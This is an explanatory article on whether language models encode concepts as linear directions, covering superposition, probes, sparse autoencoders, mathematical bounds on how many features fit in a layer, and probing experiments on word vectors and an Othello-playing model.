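# Are concepts linear directions in language models? The evidence from theory, real models and synthetic simulations

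## What the linear representation hypothesis claims

The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about how neural networks, especially language models, store information about their input. In its common form, the hypothesis is that each concept a model represents ("this text is in French", "this is a question") corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers, and that those numbers are roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts present. The idea goes back to work on word vectors in 2013, but the phrase only became common after 2022. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used it in 2022, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Much of interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals, now assumes some version of the hypothesis. The versions differ considerably,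 and a result that supports one may have no bearing on another.

### Activations, features and directions

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand. This list, called the activation, is a vector, so one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per number, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

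The dot product compares two vectors by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For (2, 1) and (3, 4), it is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives their cosine similarity, which depends only on direction. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

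A feature is a property of the input that a model may encode. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines it as any function that assigns a number to each text, whether or not a model encodes it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which popularised the hypothesis, considered the same definition and found it too broad, because "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. Restricting features to properties that humans understand seemed too narrow, since a model might discover one that nobody has named. The paper leaned towards a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and acknowledged that this was slightly circular.

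A neuron here is a single entry of the activation, and most neurons do not stand for a single concept. The essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. Only 5,203 neurons had explanations that captured more than half of the variation in their behaviour. This is why researchers look at directions, which can involve many neurons.

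### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has just two entries and a model uses it for three concepts. "French" has the vector (1, 0), "question" has (0, 1) and "about dogs" has (0.6, 0.8). A text that is very French (value 2), somewhat about dogs (value 1) and not a question (value 0) then produces the activation

2 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

We can measure how French the text is by taking the dot product of the activation with (1, 0). This gives 2.6 instead of the correct value, 2. The extra 0.6 comes from the dog feature, because its vector is not orthogonal to the French one. This kind of error, in which one active feature distorts the reading of another, is called interference.

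The reading vector (1, −0.75) does better. Its dot product is 1 with "French" and 0 with "about dogs", so it returns exactly 2. The vector that a feature adds to the activation (its representation vector) can therefore differ from the best vector for reading that feature out (its probe vector). Garg and colleagues give the example of "cat" and "happy", whose representation vectors are not orthogonal. Each probe vector is orthogonal to the other concept's representation vector, so both readings are perfect. With three concepts in two dimensions, this no longer works. The reading from the probe (1, −0.75) falls by 0.75 for every unit of "question", and no nonzero vector is orthogonal to both "question" and "about dogs".

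Encoding more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Interference between the features stays manageable for two reasons. First, a space with thousands of dimensions has room for enormous numbers of nearly orthogonal vectors, so each feature interferes only slightly with any other. Second, features are usually sparse, which means that only a few are active on a given text (researchers write L0 for the number active). Few texts are in French, about dogs and written in legal language all at once, for example, so the small interferences rarely add up.

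It is easy to construct a nonlinear encoding. Suppose a vector's two entries record whether a text is French and whether it is a question, each as 0 or 1, and the feature of interest is whether exactly one of these is true (the exclusive-or). Texts with this feature sit at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and texts without it at (0, 0) and (1, 1). A dot product with a fixed vector (w₁, w₂) gives scores of w₁ and w₂ where the feature is present, and 0 and w₁ + w₂ where it is absent. Both pairs of scores sum to w₁ + w₂, so no choice of weights can put both "present" scores above a threshold and both "absent" scores below it. The feature can be worked out from the two entries together, but it is not linearly accessible, because no dot product with one fixed vector recovers it.

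"French" and "question" are perfectly linear in that same activation. As Elhage and colleagues put it, whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features". Something close to the exclusive-or appeared in a small network that researchers trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A stone's colour is the exclusive-or of whether it belongs to the player about to move and whose turn it is. According to Lee and colleagues, reading off linearly whether a square held a black or a white stone was 62 to 75 per cent accurate, compared with 99 per cent for "my stone" or "your stone".

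An appendix to *Toy Models of Superposition* sketches a more contrived alternative, which packs two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 into a single number:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With Z = 10, the values 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.352, in which the first decimal place holds a rough copy of x and the rest holds y. Networks can only approximate the jumps in this function with steep slopes, but even a crude approximation kept the two numbers with less error than linear compression did. The authors still doubt that models do much of this. Most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly encoded feature in one step, whereas it would take several layers to unpack a non-linear one. That is a reason to expect linear encodings to be common. It does not rule the others out.

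### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe tests whether a dot product can recover a concept from an activation. Researchers gather activations for texts with known labels and fit a vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts the label from the activation h. To steer a model, researchers instead add a multiple of some vector to the activation while the model is running and check whether the output changes as intended, for instance by switching to French. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as the basis for steering, but notes that in practice directions can drift between layers or languages and that their effect can level off.

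Probes and most steering vectors need a concept to start from. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors, and it has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list z has more entries than the activation h, often many times more, and each entry is a latent. Multiplying D by z amounts to adding up the columns of D, each weighted by its latent, so the output ĥ is a weighted sum of learned vectors. Training typically minimises

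‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the activation and the second adds up the sizes of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets the balance.

The columns of D are then candidates for the feature dictionary, the full set of vectors from which the model supposedly builds its activations. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that sparse coding, an older method, solves a separate optimisation problem for every activation. The encoder replaces this with a single quick pass. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) annotates the decoder equation to show that the weighted sum assumes linear representation and that having more latents than dimensions assumes superposition.

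### Offsets, readouts and sums

These methods correspond to different readings of the word "linear". The oldest concerns offsets between pairs. In word vectors, the difference between "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between "man" and "woman", which suggests one vector that stands for the change from male to female. A second reading concerns readout: a feature is linear if a dot product with some fixed vector recovers its value. The third, which Elhage and colleagues wrote down and which sparse autoencoders assume, concerns the whole activation:

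h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

with zᵢ for the value of feature i on the text and aᵢ for its representation vector. This is linear representation in the strict sense.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that these are separate hypotheses about different mathematical objects. If we change units by multiplying the first entry of every activation by ten, and adjust the next layer so that the model behaves exactly as before, an offset between two activations becomes ten times larger in that entry, while a probe's weight there must shrink to a tenth to give the same reading. The two therefore behave differently, even though both are stored as lists of the same length. Yao, Li and Liu also find this ambiguity within single studies. In a well-known experiment on refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests, researchers added a vector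 to activations at its full length, and separately rescaled the same vector and removed the activations' component along it. Both interventions worked, but only the first depends on the vector's length.

Some of these readings are linked. If activations are sums of feature vectors, and swapping "king" for "queen" changes one feature by a fixed amount and leaves the rest alone, then the swap shifts activations by a constant offset. Lee and colleagues show in an appendix to their survey that adding α times a vector v to an activation raises its dot product with v by α‖v‖², so steering along a vector always moves a readout that uses the same vector.

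However, features can be linearly readable even when the activation is not the sum of their vectors. For example, a model could encode weather by its attributes, so that the vector for "snow" is just a blend of "cold", "white" and "wet". Dot products might recover both "snow" and "cold" quite well, but the activation for a snowy text would not be the snow vector plus the cold vector plus the others, because that would count the cold twice. Conversely, an activation can be a sum of so many feature vectors that a linear readout is inaccurate.

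*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree on how to formulate the hypothesis. It distinguishes the idea that each feature has its own direction from mathematical linearity, where two features together produce the sum of their vectors and doubling a feature doubles its vector. Its experiments suggest that some features have a direction without obeying these rules, because the quantity that varies along the direction is a coordinate, such as a position on a circle.

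### Why the sum needs constraints

The sum formula can't be tested on its own, because every activation satisfies it. For example, the activation (2.6, 0.8) equals 2.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1), and an activation of any length in any network, trained or not, can be written the same way. If each entry counts as a feature, the hypothesis always holds exactly, so it needs a further condition to rule anything out.

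The usual candidate is sparsity. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (Deng, Tao and Benton, 2023) treats linearity and sparsity as separate hypotheses. Its linear representation hypothesis is that activations are approximately weighted sums of feature vectors. Its sparsity hypothesis is that a typical activation uses far fewer features than it has dimensions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) combines the two in one definition, h = Az, where h is the activation, the columns of A are the feature vectors, and at most K entries of z are non-zero for any text.

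In the two-dimensional example, the activation (0.6, 0.8) could come from a text that is about dogs at strength 1, or from one that is French at 0.6 and a question at 0.8. The activation alone doesn't determine which, but a preference for fewer active features favours the first reading. The choice of dictionary is also ambiguous. As Yao and colleagues note, one can mix the feature vectors with any invertible matrix, undo the mixing in the coefficients, and get the same activations back. A penalty on each coefficient reduces this freedom to relabelling features and flipping signs, but such constraints do not in general remove all the ambiguity.

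Sparsity also fails as a criterion if the dictionary can grow without limit. If every activation gets its own vector, each needs only one active "feature", which is as sparse as possible but useless. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) gives a milder example. Suppose a model encodes coloured shapes with three colour vectors and three shape vectors, two of them active at a time. A large sparse autoencoder may instead learn nine vectors, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. This is sparser but doesn't match how the model encodes the shapes. A dictionary's size therefore has to count against it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* examines when a dictionary is unique if both its size and the length of the descriptions can vary, and derives a property that would distinguish a natural dictionary. If texts exist that span every combination of features,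 any dictionary with one vector fewer than the natural one that still describes every text perfectly must use twice as many vectors for some text.

The other way to give the formula content is to fix the features before looking at the activations, as Zhang and McCoy (2026) do in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They point out that a plain sum of concepts cannot distinguish the sequence 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. So they use pairs of a content and a position, such as "chef as subject", and build each pair's vector from a word vector and a role vector. They then fit sums of these pair vectors to the activations of three language models on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The sums for about 29,000 possible sentences thus use only about 160 pair vectors, with three in each sum.

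The sums explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in every language model tested, and more than 90 per cent in models designed for sentence embeddings. The sums could have fitted poorly, so this result is better evidence for the sum version than a decomposition whose features were free to adapt. But the test covered only one sentence template, and the sums may leave over a third of the variation in the language models unexplained.

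### Strong and weak forms

How many features a model encodes linearly is a separate question from what "linearly" means. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, split the hypothesis in two. In the weak form, networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions; in the strong form, they represent all or the vast majority this way. He calls the direction an "atom" and reserves "feature" for the property it stands for. He considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, because confirmed examples, however many, provide little evidence about the features nobody has found.

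The difference matters for one proposal to make AI systems safe, which is to list all of a model's features and check whether any are dangerous. That plan works only if the strong form is true. It also depends on what Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption, that each direction has one meaning which a person can understand in isolation. He regards this as a further claim that could fail even if the strong form were true. For instance, a program's loop counter is a well-defined variable that corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, and a network might well have variables like it.

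Smith's main argument against the strong form borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system can behave as if it knew something without storing it anywhere as a separate item. For example, a chess program may choose one move over another after searching hundreds of moves deep. The decision must be represented somewhere inside the program, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole, not in any variable that one could read. The argument only shows that this is possible. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, and he does not try to measure how much of a model's knowledge is tacit in this sense, which is an empirical question.

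### Making the claim testable

The strong form can be proven wrong, and features that models appear to encode as circles, such as the days of the week, count against it. Lee and colleagues argue that no counterexample can refute the weak form, because it covers only some features and a defender can always reply that the feature in question is not one of them. They conclude that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. A claim that could be proven wrong must specify the model, the place in the model (usually a layer), the feature and the dataset.

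Their examples show why each is needed. GloVe, a set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of analogies on one test and under 30 per cent on a larger one. One study of gender looked at pairs like "king" and "queen", and another looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses, so both could report a linear "gender" feature while testing different things. Theoretical results mostly concern the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Each new model also has its own activation space, so results from an older model may not hold for it.

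The survey also separates the formation of a representation from its use. A probe tests formation, that is, whether the feature is there to be read from the activation. It cannot establish that the model relies on what the probe finds, and for that one has to change the activation and observe the output. The definition that Lee and colleagues propose covers both. Fix a model, a location in it, a distribution of inputs x, a function y(x) that gives the correct value of the feature, a loss function that scores errors and a tolerance ε. The model linearly represents the feature at that location if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that

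average over x of loss(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε,

where h(x) is the activation for input x. The model causally uses the representation if a specified intervention on h(x) produces the corresponding change in its output. So "this model linearly represents French at layer 12, on this collection of news articles, with at most 2 per cent errors" is false if no linear classifier can reach 98 per cent accuracy there.

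The Othello network shows why such precision matters. When researchers could not read black and white stones linearly, Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, suggested that the network might be using other features. This amounted to a prediction that some other set of features would turn out to be linear. Without that prediction, the suggestion would be the kind of evasion the survey complains of. Neel Nanda, who went on to find the linear features "mine" and "yours", argues in a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues that the hypothesis had run a real risk of being refuted. Changing the features is legitimate as long as the new claim is specific enough to be refuted too.

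The definition has gaps of its own. The tolerance means little without a baseline. If one text in a hundred is in French, a classifier that ignores the activation and always answers no is right 99 per cent of the time, and it satisfies the formula with W set to zero. More seriously, the condition for formation is a version of the readout claim, applied to one feature at a time. A model could meet it for every feature anyone names even if its activations are nothing like the sparse sum of feature vectors that sparse autoencoders assume.

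## How many feature directions fit in one layer

A space of d dimensions has at most d directions that are all at right angles to each other. If a layer with 768 numbers per token holds many thousands of features, some of their vectors must overlap. We can calculate fairly precisely how much they must overlap, and how much error this causes when a later layer or a researcher reads the features back.

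### Random directions are nearly orthogonal

The cosine similarity of two vectors of length 1 that point in random directions in d dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.036 in 768. Rotating the whole space doesn't change the angle between the vectors, so we can rotate it until the first vector is (1, 0, …, 0). Their cosine similarity is then the first entry of the second vector. This entry is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages 0. The squares of all d entries add up to 1 and all entries have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The standard deviation is the square root of this average, 1/√d.

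*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) shows that the angle θ between two random directions in d dimensions has a density proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). In two dimensions, all angles are equally likely. As d grows, the density concentrates around 90 degrees, and from about five dimensions it is close to a normal curve. In 768 dimensions, about 95 per cent of random pairs are within 4 degrees of a right angle.

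### Exponentially many directions at a fixed tolerance

A large set of directions contains a huge number of pairs, and a few of them will be closer than is typical. To bound the worst pair, Garg and colleagues use a standard argument. Fill each vector with d random signs, all divided by √d so that the vector has length 1. The cosine of two such vectors is then the average of d random signs, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays from zero:

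probability that |cosine| > μ ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2).

With m vectors there are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds the tolerance μ is less than m² exp(−dμ²/2). If this is at most 1, some choice of signs has no bad pair at all. That holds for every m up to

exp(dμ²/4).

The number of directions therefore grows exponentially with the dimension, and doubling d squares it. The tolerance matters even more, because it enters as a square. This is how many directions the argument guarantees:

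| Largest cosine allowed | 768 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 28,000 |
| 0.2 | 2,200 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.3 | 32 million | 10⁴⁰ |

The top left figure is far below the 768 exactly orthogonal directions that exist anyway, so "exponentially many" means little when the tolerance is strict and the layer is narrow. (These are guarantees from one simple construction, so better arrangements may hold more.)

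The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result from 1984, describes the same phenomenon in terms of distances. By this lemma, one can map any m points into a space with a number of dimensions of order log(m)/μ², while changing the distances between them by a factor of at most about 1 ± μ. Apply it to the origin and the m unit vectors along the axes of an m-dimensional space. After the mapping, each vector still has a length of about 1 and is still about √2 away from every other. Since

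‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u·v,

the dot products must all be close to zero. So m orthogonal directions have become m nearly orthogonal ones in a much smaller space.

Keeping pairs of vectors apart is only part of the problem, because an activation is a sum of several vectors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, which is as far apart as three vectors can be. If all three features are active with the same strength, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, just as it is for a text with none of the three features. No decoder can then tell the two texts apart.

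### An example with 16,384 features

Suppose a layer has 768 dimensions and encodes 16,384 features in random directions, with 34 of them active on any given text, each with coefficient 1. These sizes come from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark of artificial activations.

We can estimate how close a feature's nearest neighbour is from the number of other features, 16,383. We expect about one of them to have a cosine beyond the threshold that a random pair exceeds with probability 1/16,383. For a normal distribution, this threshold is 4.0 standard deviations from zero in either direction, a cosine of 4.0 × 0.036 ≈ 0.145. The average over all features is slightly higher, about 0.15, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso obtain the same value from the exact distribution. Their shortcut formula, √(ln m / d), gives only 0.11 because it lacks a factor of 2 under the root. The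 closest of all 134 million pairs has a cosine of about 0.2, an angle of about 78 degrees, according to the limiting law that Cai and colleagues derived.

Now read the features back by taking the dot product of the activation with each feature's own vector. For a feature that is absent, the correct answer is 0, but the reading is the sum of 34 random cosines. Independent errors partly cancel, so their standard deviation grows with the square root of their number:

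√(34/768) ≈ 0.21.

For a feature that is present, the reading is 1 plus 33 such cosines, with almost the same spread.

A natural rule is to call a feature present when its reading exceeds 0.5. For an absent feature, 0.5 is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal variable exceeds that with probability 0.0087. With 16,350 absent features, this gives about 140 false alarms per text. The rule misses an active feature in only about one text in four, but roughly four out of five features it flags are absent. Raising the threshold to 0.8 cuts the false alarms to about one per text, but the rule then misses five or six of the 34 active features.

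The size of the interference depends on the ratio of active features to dimensions and barely on the total number of features. However, adding more features creates more chances to misread one of them.

Better directions or better probes would not help much here. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove a lower limit that holds for any choice of feature vectors and any linear readout. If each probe responds with exactly 1 to its own feature, then its squared response to another feature, averaged over all pairs, is at least

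(m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

In the example this limit is 0.00124, compared with 1/768 = 0.00130 for random vectors that serve as their own probes. Reaching the limit would reduce the interference from 0.210 to 0.205 and still leave about 120 false alarms. This calculation assumes that all features are equally likely to be active. If a few features were active on most texts, tilting the probes away from those few could reduce the interference further.

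### Representation vectors and probe vectors

So far we have used the same vector to write a feature into the activation and to read it out. Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers had often treated as equivalent. The first, linear representation, is that activations are weighted sums of representation vectors. The second, linear accessibility, is that probe vectors recover the features' values to within some error ε.

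The example of "cat" and "happy" showed that two representation vectors can overlap without spoiling the reading of either feature. But each feature's probe must overlap only slightly with every other feature's representation vector.

Features can remain readable even when their representation vectors are all similar and each is nearly orthogonal to its own probe. One example uses nearly orthogonal unit vectors: a vector cᵢ for each feature, plus two more, p and q. The representation vectors are cᵢ + 3p and the probe vectors are cᵢ + 3q. Because the representation vectors share the component 3p, any two of them have a cosine of about 0.9, and the probes are equally similar to one another because they share 3q. A feature's own probe and representation vector have a cosine of only about 0.1. Every feature is still readable if the overlaps between the original vectors are small enough, because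 the probes are nearly orthogonal to p.

The paper also proves that such arrangements need long vectors, which in this example have a length of about 3.2. If all representation and probe vectors have a length of at most 1, then as the permitted error shrinks to zero, each probe must line up with its own representation vector and the vectors of different features must become orthogonal. Without this limit on length, a high cosine between two concept vectors is compatible with perfect readout, which makes it harder to test the hypothesis by measuring orthogonality in real models. A feature's probe can also differ from its representation vector, so it is unsurprising that a sparse autoencoder's encoder and decoder learn different vectors for the same latent.

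### Width needed for non-linear decoding

If at most k of a layer's m features are active, a constant multiple of k log(m/k) dimensions is enough for a non-linear decoder to recover every feature exactly. This result comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that studies how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a small number of weighted sums.

The decoder in this result returns the coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that reproduce the activation exactly. The coefficient it gives one feature depends on which other features it uses, so it is not a dot product with a fixed vector. If "French" already explains part of the activation, the decoder does not also count that part toward "about dogs".

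The proof uses the fact that a random set of feature vectors approximately preserves the length of every sparse list of coefficients. Two different lists with at most k active features differ in at most 2k places. If both produced the same activation, the feature vectors would map their difference, a nonzero sparse list, to zero and so fail to preserve its length. The activation therefore determines the list. The factor k log(m/k) arises because the property has to hold for every set of 2k features, and the logarithm of the number of such sets is of this order. A further argument shows that minimising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values finds the right list.

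*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that this method fails sharply below roughly that number of dimensions. It also notes that researchers have used the bound to estimate how many features a network could hold in superposition.

In the example, k ln(m/k) is about 210, well below 768. The 768 numbers can also easily carry the roughly 350 bits needed to specify which 34 of 16,384 features are active. A linear readout produces the 140 false alarms because it extracts this information badly, even where the activation contains it.

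### Width needed for linear decoding

A neuron in the next layer starts by computing a dot product, so linear decoding is the more relevant case for a network that has to use its features quickly. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are needed for one fixed set of linear probes to read all m features with error below ε, for every combination of at most k active features with values between −1 and 1. They prove that, for fixed ε, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough and at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. The two bounds nearly match, and both grow roughly with the square of k, whereas the number of dimensions needed for non-linear decoding grows roughly in proportion to k.

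The proof that k² log m dimensions suffice uses the random sign vectors from earlier. If no two vectors have a cosine above ε/k, then k active features can shift a reading by at most k × ε/k = ε. Setting μ = ε/k in the earlier bound gives a dimension of order k² log(m)/ε². For a fixed k and ε, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The lower bound is harder, because it must also cover unusual arrangements such as the one with the shared component p. The proof considers a table with one row per probe and one column per representation vector, where each entry is the dot product of the two. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, since each probe has to detect its own feature. The argument then runs as follows:

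1. Suppose some row has 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value. At least k of them have the same sign. A text with exactly those k features would shift the reading by more than ε, so a valid code can't contain such a row.
2. The table is a product of two matrices that pass through d dimensions, so its rank (the number of independent rows) is at most d. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains at least one pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
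3. Draw a graph with a link between every two features that interfere this much. By Turán's theorem, a graph in which every large group contains a link must have many links overall. Some row then has at least 2k large entries, which step 1 ruled out.

Garg and colleagues show that a neuron's bias and activation function do not reduce the required order of growth, even though they let it ignore small readings. The same lower bound applies even if features are simply on or off and each probe only has to place them on the correct side of a threshold.

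These theorems describe growth, but neither sets a useful limit for the 768-dimensional example because the constants matter at realistic sizes. For k = 34 active features out of 16,384 and an error of ε = 0.5, the construction in the proof needs about 180,000 dimensions, whereas giving every feature its own dimension would take only 16,384. The construction needs fewer dimensions than features only above about 230,000 features. Beyond that, the number of dimensions grows very slowly, reaching about 380,000 for a billion features. With the same k and ε, the proof of the lower bound covers only codes with more than about 790,000 features.

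### Worst cases and typical texts

The square of k comes from requiring the readout to work for every possible combination of features. In the worst case, all k interferences have the same sign and add up to about k/√d, so keeping their sum below ε requires d to grow with k². On a typical text, their signs are random and they add up to only about √(k/d), so d only needs to grow with k.

In the example, an absent feature typically has a reading of 0, give or take 0.21. But if the 34 active features were the ones whose vectors point most in the direction of that absent feature, its reading would be about 3.9, nearly four times the normal reading of a present feature.

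Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a guarantee for the typical case. With random feature vectors and a set of active features chosen independently of them, all m readings are within ε of the truth, except with probability δ, if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

For the example, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 1 per cent, this gives about 4,100 dimensions, a realistic width for a language model. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, the observed failure rate approached the rate predicted by a normal approximation as failures became rare.

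A code can do very well on average and still have no worst-case guarantee, as a small example from Shi and colleagues shows. It stores two on-off features in a single number, h = z₁ − z₂. A decoder estimates the first feature as h and the second as −h, and replaces negative estimates with zero. If each feature is active on one text in a hundred, independently of the other, this decoder explains 99 per cent of the variance of each feature, while the best purely linear readout explains 50 per cent. When both features are active, however, h is 0 and the decoder misses both.

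Whether the worst-case or typical-case standard is appropriate for a language model depends on which features occur together. The worst-case theorems cover combinations of features that may never appear in any text, so their requirements are probably too strict. The typical-case result assumes that a feature's direction is unrelated to which other features are active with it. If related features have similar vectors and also tend to be active together, the interferences will often share a sign, and the calculation with random signs will be too optimistic. A model could also do better than random by separating the directions of features that often co-occur. Deciding between these possibilities requires data on real features.

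### From possible codes to real models

Storing features is also easier than computing with them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit on networks that must compute any requested list of pairwise combinations of features, such as "in French and a question". With a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, a network of width d can compute at most on the order of d²/log d combinations, although a layer of the same width could store exponentially many such features. Garg and colleagues similarly note of their own theorem that the next layer cannot read out exponentially many features one by one, because it has only as many probes as neurons.

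The larger limitation is that all these results concern codes designed by someone who knows every feature in advance. The theorems prove that suitable representation and probe vectors exist, but not that training finds them. The 16,384 nearly orthogonal directions in the example exist in every 768-dimensional space, including the activation space of an untrained network.

For the same reason, low interference in a trained model would be weak evidence that the model had learned an efficient code. When Borobia and colleagues generated seven sets of random vectors and gave each set the best linear readout, the average squared interference was within 0.05 per cent of the theoretical minimum. Readable features are also inconclusive evidence. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that suitable random one-layer networks make all pairwise combinations of sparse on-off inputs linearly readable, without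 having learned to use any of them.

The mathematics removes one objection to the linear representation hypothesis, that a layer has too few dimensions for all the concepts a model seems to need. Experiments on a given model are still needed to show whether it encodes its concepts this way. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, a follow-up by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, adopts the hypothesis as a postulate, derives predictions from it, and notes that its uniqueness theorem does not prove that such features exist. Vompa calls the connection between his guarantees and the workings of language models speculative.

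## Probing and intervention experiments in language models

The most direct way to find out whether a trained model encodes a concept as a direction is to choose the concept first, such as "female" or "a stone of mine", then look for a matching direction and test it by probing or steering.

### Word offsets

The early experiments used word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, computed "king" − "man" + "woman" and got a vector very close to the one for "queen". They concluded that each relation has its own characteristic vector offset. This calculation became a standard test. To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", researchers compute the sum and choose the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it.

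The GloVe vectors of Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) scored about 75 per cent on the most popular early analogy test, a Google dataset with 14 relations. In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) introduced a broader test, BATS, with 40 relations and 99,200 questions. They trained their own GloVe vectors, which scored 80.4 per cent on the Google test and 28.5 per cent on BATS. The choice of relations explains much of the gap. Pairs of capitals and countries made up 57 per cent of the Google test's semantic questions, and offsets work well on those. Offsets do badly on synonyms, and of the ten BATS relations that add a prefix or suffix to make a new word ("life" and "lifeless"), only three reached 20 per cent.

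Even the high scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the standard procedure doesn't allow any of the three question words as an answer. Linzen (2016) lifted this restriction in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, and the method returned the starting word ("king" in the example) 93 per cent of the time. With the restriction in place, he solved 70 per cent of the plural questions by ignoring the offset and picking the starting word's nearest neighbour. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still solved 45 per cent. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) found that accuracy falls as the correct answer gets further from the starting word.

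However, getting "king" back doesn't mean that the two pairs share no direction. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) splits the score into parts to show why. Suppose all word vectors have length 1, and write o₁ for "woman" − "man" and o₂ for "queen" − "king". Then "queen" beats "king" as the answer only if

o₁·o₂ > ‖o₂‖² / 2.

To pass the test, two equally long offsets need a cosine similarity above 0.5. A cosine of 0.4 would fail, although in 300 dimensions it is about seven standard deviations above the average for random directions. Rogers and colleagues also cite a supervised method that recovered some relations that offsets had missed. So word vectors contain linear traces of many relations, but only some of those relations match a single fixed offset, and only roughly.

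### The Othello board

The Othello network from the exclusive-or example is a small language model with 8 layers and 512 numbers per activation. It learned to predict legal next moves without being given the rules or the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used probes on the network's activations to classify each of the board's 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with an extra non-linear layer did well, so the network seemed to encode the board non-linearly.

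*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) kept the linear probes but changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the earliest layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
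| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gives an accuracy of 61.8 per cent. Most of the 75 per cent in the first row probably comes from empty squares, which are the same under both sets of labels. Averaged over a game, slightly under half of the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each stone at random would score about 73 per cent. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", and success even with a one-layer network.

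Nanda and colleagues chose the new labels after the old ones had failed, but they had little freedom to force a linear result. A single rule relabelled all 64 squares in every game, and it cut the probe's error from 25 per cent to less than 1 per cent on games they had not used to fit it. A linear probe on an untrained network was less than 40 per cent accurate.

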